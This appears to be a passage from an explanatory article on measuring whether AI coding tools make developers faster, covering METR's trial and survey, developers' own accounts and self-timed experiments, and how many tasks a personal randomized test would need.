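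People may remember successes better than failures. In the earlier example of a 15-minute task, the expert finishes in eight minutes 40% of the time but loses four minutes on average, so someone who mainly remembers the eight-minute tasks will think that chat saves time. The trial did not test this, but Quentin Anthony, one of the participants, described something similar. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) quotes him as saying that developers treat language models "more like a magic bullet" than a tool. He also compared them to a button that might solve the whole problem at once, which is more fun to press than debugging by hand.

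Developers can also misjudge how long a task would take by hand. In the trial's sentence-splitting task, the developer expected to need an hour without AI and took 24 minutes. If the coin had assigned AI and the fix had taken 45 minutes, the developer would have thought they had saved 15 minutes when they had lost 21. But this can't explain the gap if developers usually underestimate manual work. Shore (2026) says in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* that software teams nearly always underestimate how long work will take, which would make AI look worse by comparison.

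Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, warned against settling on one cause of the slowdown in a reply that Willison reproduced. He said readers of surprising results are tempted to pick the one factor that matches their own experience. The same caution applies to explanations of why developers didn't notice the slowdown.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, when coding agents were much better than in the first trial, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. On average they had been programming for 12 years and using coding agents for seven months.

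The median respondent reported being three times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much more valuable their work had become, in three ways:

- how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value. Answers to the first and third questions should have roughly matched but didn't, which suggests that people find these quantities hard to estimate.

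AI changes which tasks people do, so they can work three times as fast without producing three times the value. For example, a researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but matters little to the project. METR calls work like this "Cadillac tasks."

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, describe this mathematically. A person has a fixed amount of time and chooses how much of each task to do, to make the total value $u$ as large as possible. Suppose task $j$ takes $t_j$ hours without AI and $t'_j$ with it, and the person does an amount $x_j$ of it before AI and $x'_j$ afterwards. Under some simplifying assumptions,

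$$\frac{\sum_j t_j x_j}{\sum_j t'_j x_j} \;\le\; \frac{u(x')}{u(x)} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_j t_j x'_j}{\sum_j t'_j x'_j}$$

Suppose that doubling the amount of every task doubles the total value. With AI, a person could keep their old mix of tasks and do more of each, so value must rise by at least the speedup on the old tasks. Before AI, they could have done a scaled-down version of the new mix but chose something at least as good, so value can't rise by more than the speedup on the new tasks.

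In a more extreme version of METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests, a document still takes an hour with or without AI, but a pull request takes five hours by hand and one with AI. Value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so the engineer does best by splitting an eight-hour day evenly between them. That produces four documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and four of each with AI.

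| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old tasks | 8 hours by hand, 4.8 with AI | 1.67 times |
| Value of the day's work | from about 1.79 to 4 | 2.24 times |
| Speed on the new tasks | 24 hours by hand, 8 with AI | 3 times |

This engineer could truthfully report a threefold gain in speed and a gain of about 2.2 times in value, similar to what METR's respondents reported. But the argument depends on people knowing how much time AI saves them on each task. METR notes that people divide their time according to the savings they perceive, so a developer who wrongly thinks AI speeds up a task may do more of it and produce less.

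Some evidence suggests that people use AI for many tasks they would not otherwise have done. In its analysis of Claude Code transcripts from January 2026, METR checked eight pull requests by one staff member. Without AI, that person would have skipped about 3.5 of them, which made up 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which respondents put the share of such work at 27%.

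### Why METR doubts the reported gains

METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR's best guess is that they knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed in the 2025 trial and lowered their answers accordingly, which would mean other respondents' answers were too high. But the staff may have corrected too much, or their work may benefit less from AI.

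METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR is confident that both overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions didn't fit its sense of what agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thinks this increased the quantity of work more than its value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

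The sample may also lean towards people with strong opinions about AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts.

Respondents' memories of 2025 are another reason for doubt. The median respondent recalled producing 1.3 times as much value with AI in March 2025. If that were a gain in speed, it would mean 23% less time, close to what the developers in METR's first trial believed. Those developers did much of their work in that month and were slower with AI. The survey asked different people about different work, so its respondents could still be right, but they may also have overestimated their gains.

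People's own estimates of their time savings aren't always higher than those from other methods. METR estimated from transcripts that the tasks seven staff members did with Claude Code would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. Several of them also estimated their own savings, and every answer was below the calculated figure. METR used a language model for the calculation, and its estimates of how long tasks would take without AI were usually longer than people's, which may explain the difference.

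METR still considers the survey's averages plausible. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence because employers receive most of the value of the work and the answers varied widely.

### Accounts from the trial's participants

The participant who maintains jsdom, a JavaScript imitation of a web browser, completed 19 tasks in March and April 2025, nine of them with AI allowed. They mostly used Cursor's agent with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro. For repetitive tests, they refined a prompt until the agent wrote three or four in a row that needed no changes. Then the agent would go bizarrely wrong, and they had to restart the session and paste the prompt in again. On another task, Gemini kept trying to add a constant that did not exist in the web standard and produced long justifications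 for it.

This developer found some of the work more engaging with AI because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game. But they didn't think it was faster, and in hindsight they weren't surprised that AI had slowed them down even though it felt like a speedup. Without AI, they had just sat down and coded small tasks in a project they knew well.

The account shows how restarts and refinements can take up time, but it can't show how much slower this developer was. Two of the AI tasks, forecast at 30 minutes and an hour, took more than four hours each. The developer wondered whether they had just been unlucky and, with 19 tasks, could not rule that out. The researchers gave another participant an individual result with an interval from a 40% speedup to a 200% slowdown.

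The same uncertainty applies to Anthony, one of the four developers who were faster with AI. The Decoder reports a 38% cut in Anthony's task times, a larger gain than The Pragmatic Engineer described. Anthony uses models only where they are reliable, which is sensible and may have worked, but each participant finished only about 15 tasks, too few to rule out luck. By a rough calculation, if AI had slowed all 16 developers by the same 19%, four or five would still have appeared faster by chance, and the luckiest would have appeared to save about 30% of their time.

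Other developers said the trial contradicted their experience. One had spent a month working intensively with coding agents, mostly on new projects and in unfamiliar code. This developer had Claude Code ask clarifying questions and plan the work before it wrote anything, and switched to other projects while it ran. The researchers had said their results were compatible with gains on that kind of work, so the developer's account doesn't really conflict with the trial.

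This developer also described days when they stared at the editor for an hour or more, unable to start, and said agents helped them begin. A trial that times tasks only once someone has started them would miss that benefit.

### Developers who timed their own work

A few developers have measured their own speed. Judge (2025), in *Where's the Shovelware?*, had told someone that AI made the work about 25% faster, but began to doubt this after reading about the METR trial. Judge timed tasks with and without AI and found that those with AI took a median of 21% longer. The difference was not statistically significant, and Judge calculated that it would take another four months of data to tell whether AI was helping or hurting. Judge felt able to rule out a doubling of speed, however.

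Judge also asks why there is no flood of shovelware (cheap software released in bulk) if AI makes developers so productive. Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, replied that much of the data on new software ended around March or April 2025, just when the tools became good. Later evidence partly supports Searls. Demirer and colleagues found sharp increases in new apps in two of the four marketplaces they studied, though total use of new apps had not risen.

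The most carefully described self-test is *Agentic coding* (2026), in which a developer recorded 52 small tasks between October 2025 and March 2026. They estimated how long each task would take by hand, then tossed a coin to decide whether to use AI. For the AI tasks, they described the work to an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model. For the others, they wrote most of the code themselves but could still ask a model simple questions, such as how to join two lists.

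By geometric mean, the 27 tasks with the agent took 34% longer than estimated, and the 25 tasks by hand took 8% longer. (The summary gives 1% for the tasks by hand, but the table gives 8%.) Relative to the estimates, the agent tasks took about 24% longer than the tasks by hand. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% interval from 14% less time to 78% more, so the test can't show whether the agent sped up the work or slowed it down. The developer fully reviewed the agent's code and often reworked large parts of it. A stronger model's code might have needed less reworking.

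### Experienced programmers who report large gains

In *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?*, the veteran programmer Avdi Grimm describes a year of writing far more code with agents than before, and considers much of it among the best-structured and most thoroughly tested of Grimm's career. The work included new features, fixes for old bugs, and large refactorings. Grimm reviews the code closely and uses automated checks that block the agent when its code doesn't meet set standards.

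Grimm's account is more persuasive because it comes from a reluctant user with strong objections to the AI industry, but Grimm is also building a course on coding agents. The essay doesn't name a tool or give any times. Grimm could not have taken on many of the projects before, so there is no manual time to compare them with. They are evidence of more valuable work, but they don't show how much faster Grimm is on an ordinary task.

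The founder of the software company iximiuz Labs, a developer with more than 15 years of experience, gives a similar account in *A grounded take on agentic coding for production environments*. In about a month, they added or rewrote at least 50,000 lines in a production system that had about 100,000 lines at the start. That is roughly 2,500 lines per working day, far more than most people could write by hand. But lines of code are a poor measure of finished work, and Demirer and colleagues found that the number of lines rose far more than the number of software releases.

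The founder also thinks that familiarity with the code matters more than ever, because agents produce code so quickly that someone has to keep it maintainable. But in METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down more on tasks they knew well. Both can be true, because someone who knows the code can direct and check an agent better but also needs less time to do the work by hand. A weak agent therefore has less time to save them. As agents have improved, the first effect may have become more important relative to the second.

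### How a developer could test their own speed

A developer can run a small version of the METR trial on their own work. They first list real tasks, decide what counts as finished, and estimate how long each would take by hand. Then they toss a coin for each task to decide whether to use AI. If the list leaves out tasks they would hate to do without AI, the test will miss the cases where AI helps most.

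They then record all the time each task takes, including failed prompts, waiting and rewriting code by hand. If they give up on the model halfway through, the task still counts as an AI task. Otherwise the model's worst failures would be counted in the group without AI and make working by hand look slower. They should also add time spent on review comments and on bugs that turn up within, say, the next month.

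Developers who time their own work can keep the record simple by doing one task at a time, since METR found that times became unreliable when developers ran several agents at once. A developer who normally runs several agents would have to compare whole days instead, tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to use AI that day.

At the end, they divide each task's actual time by its estimate and compare the geometric means of the two groups. Shore warns that estimates can't show whether a team is fast or slow. Here the estimates only adjust for task size, and because the developer makes them before the coin toss, any general optimism affects both groups equally.

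The number of tasks needed depends on how much times vary. METR's interval of +2% to +39% from 246 tasks implies a standard deviation of about 0.62 in the logarithm of task time, after adjusting for the forecast. The figures in *Agentic coding* imply nearly the same. To detect a change in completion time $S$ four times out of five, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs about

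$$N \approx \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.62^2}{\left[\ln(1+S)\right]^2} \approx \frac{12}{\left[\ln(1+S)\right]^2}$$

tasks in total, split evenly between the two groups.

| True change in completion time | Tasks needed | Hours of work, at two hours per task by hand |
|---|---|---|
| −50% | 25 | about 40 |
| −33% | 75 | about 125 |
| −20% | 240 | about 430 |
| +19% | 400 | about 880 |
| −10% | 1,100 | about 2,100 |

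A few weeks of ordinary work can therefore show a developer whether AI halves their task times. Detecting a 20% saving takes almost three months of full-time work, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one they are testing. Both tests would be shorter if the developer's estimates predicted task times unusually well, or if the tasks were similar to one another.

Developers who refuse to work without AI can randomly assign each task to one of two models, or to either chat or an agent. METR made a similar comparison in its pilot on a fixed research task, where people were about 1.8 times as fast with the newer model as with the older one. A developer would need about 35 of their own tasks to detect a difference that large, and the result wouldn't show whether either model was faster than working by hand.
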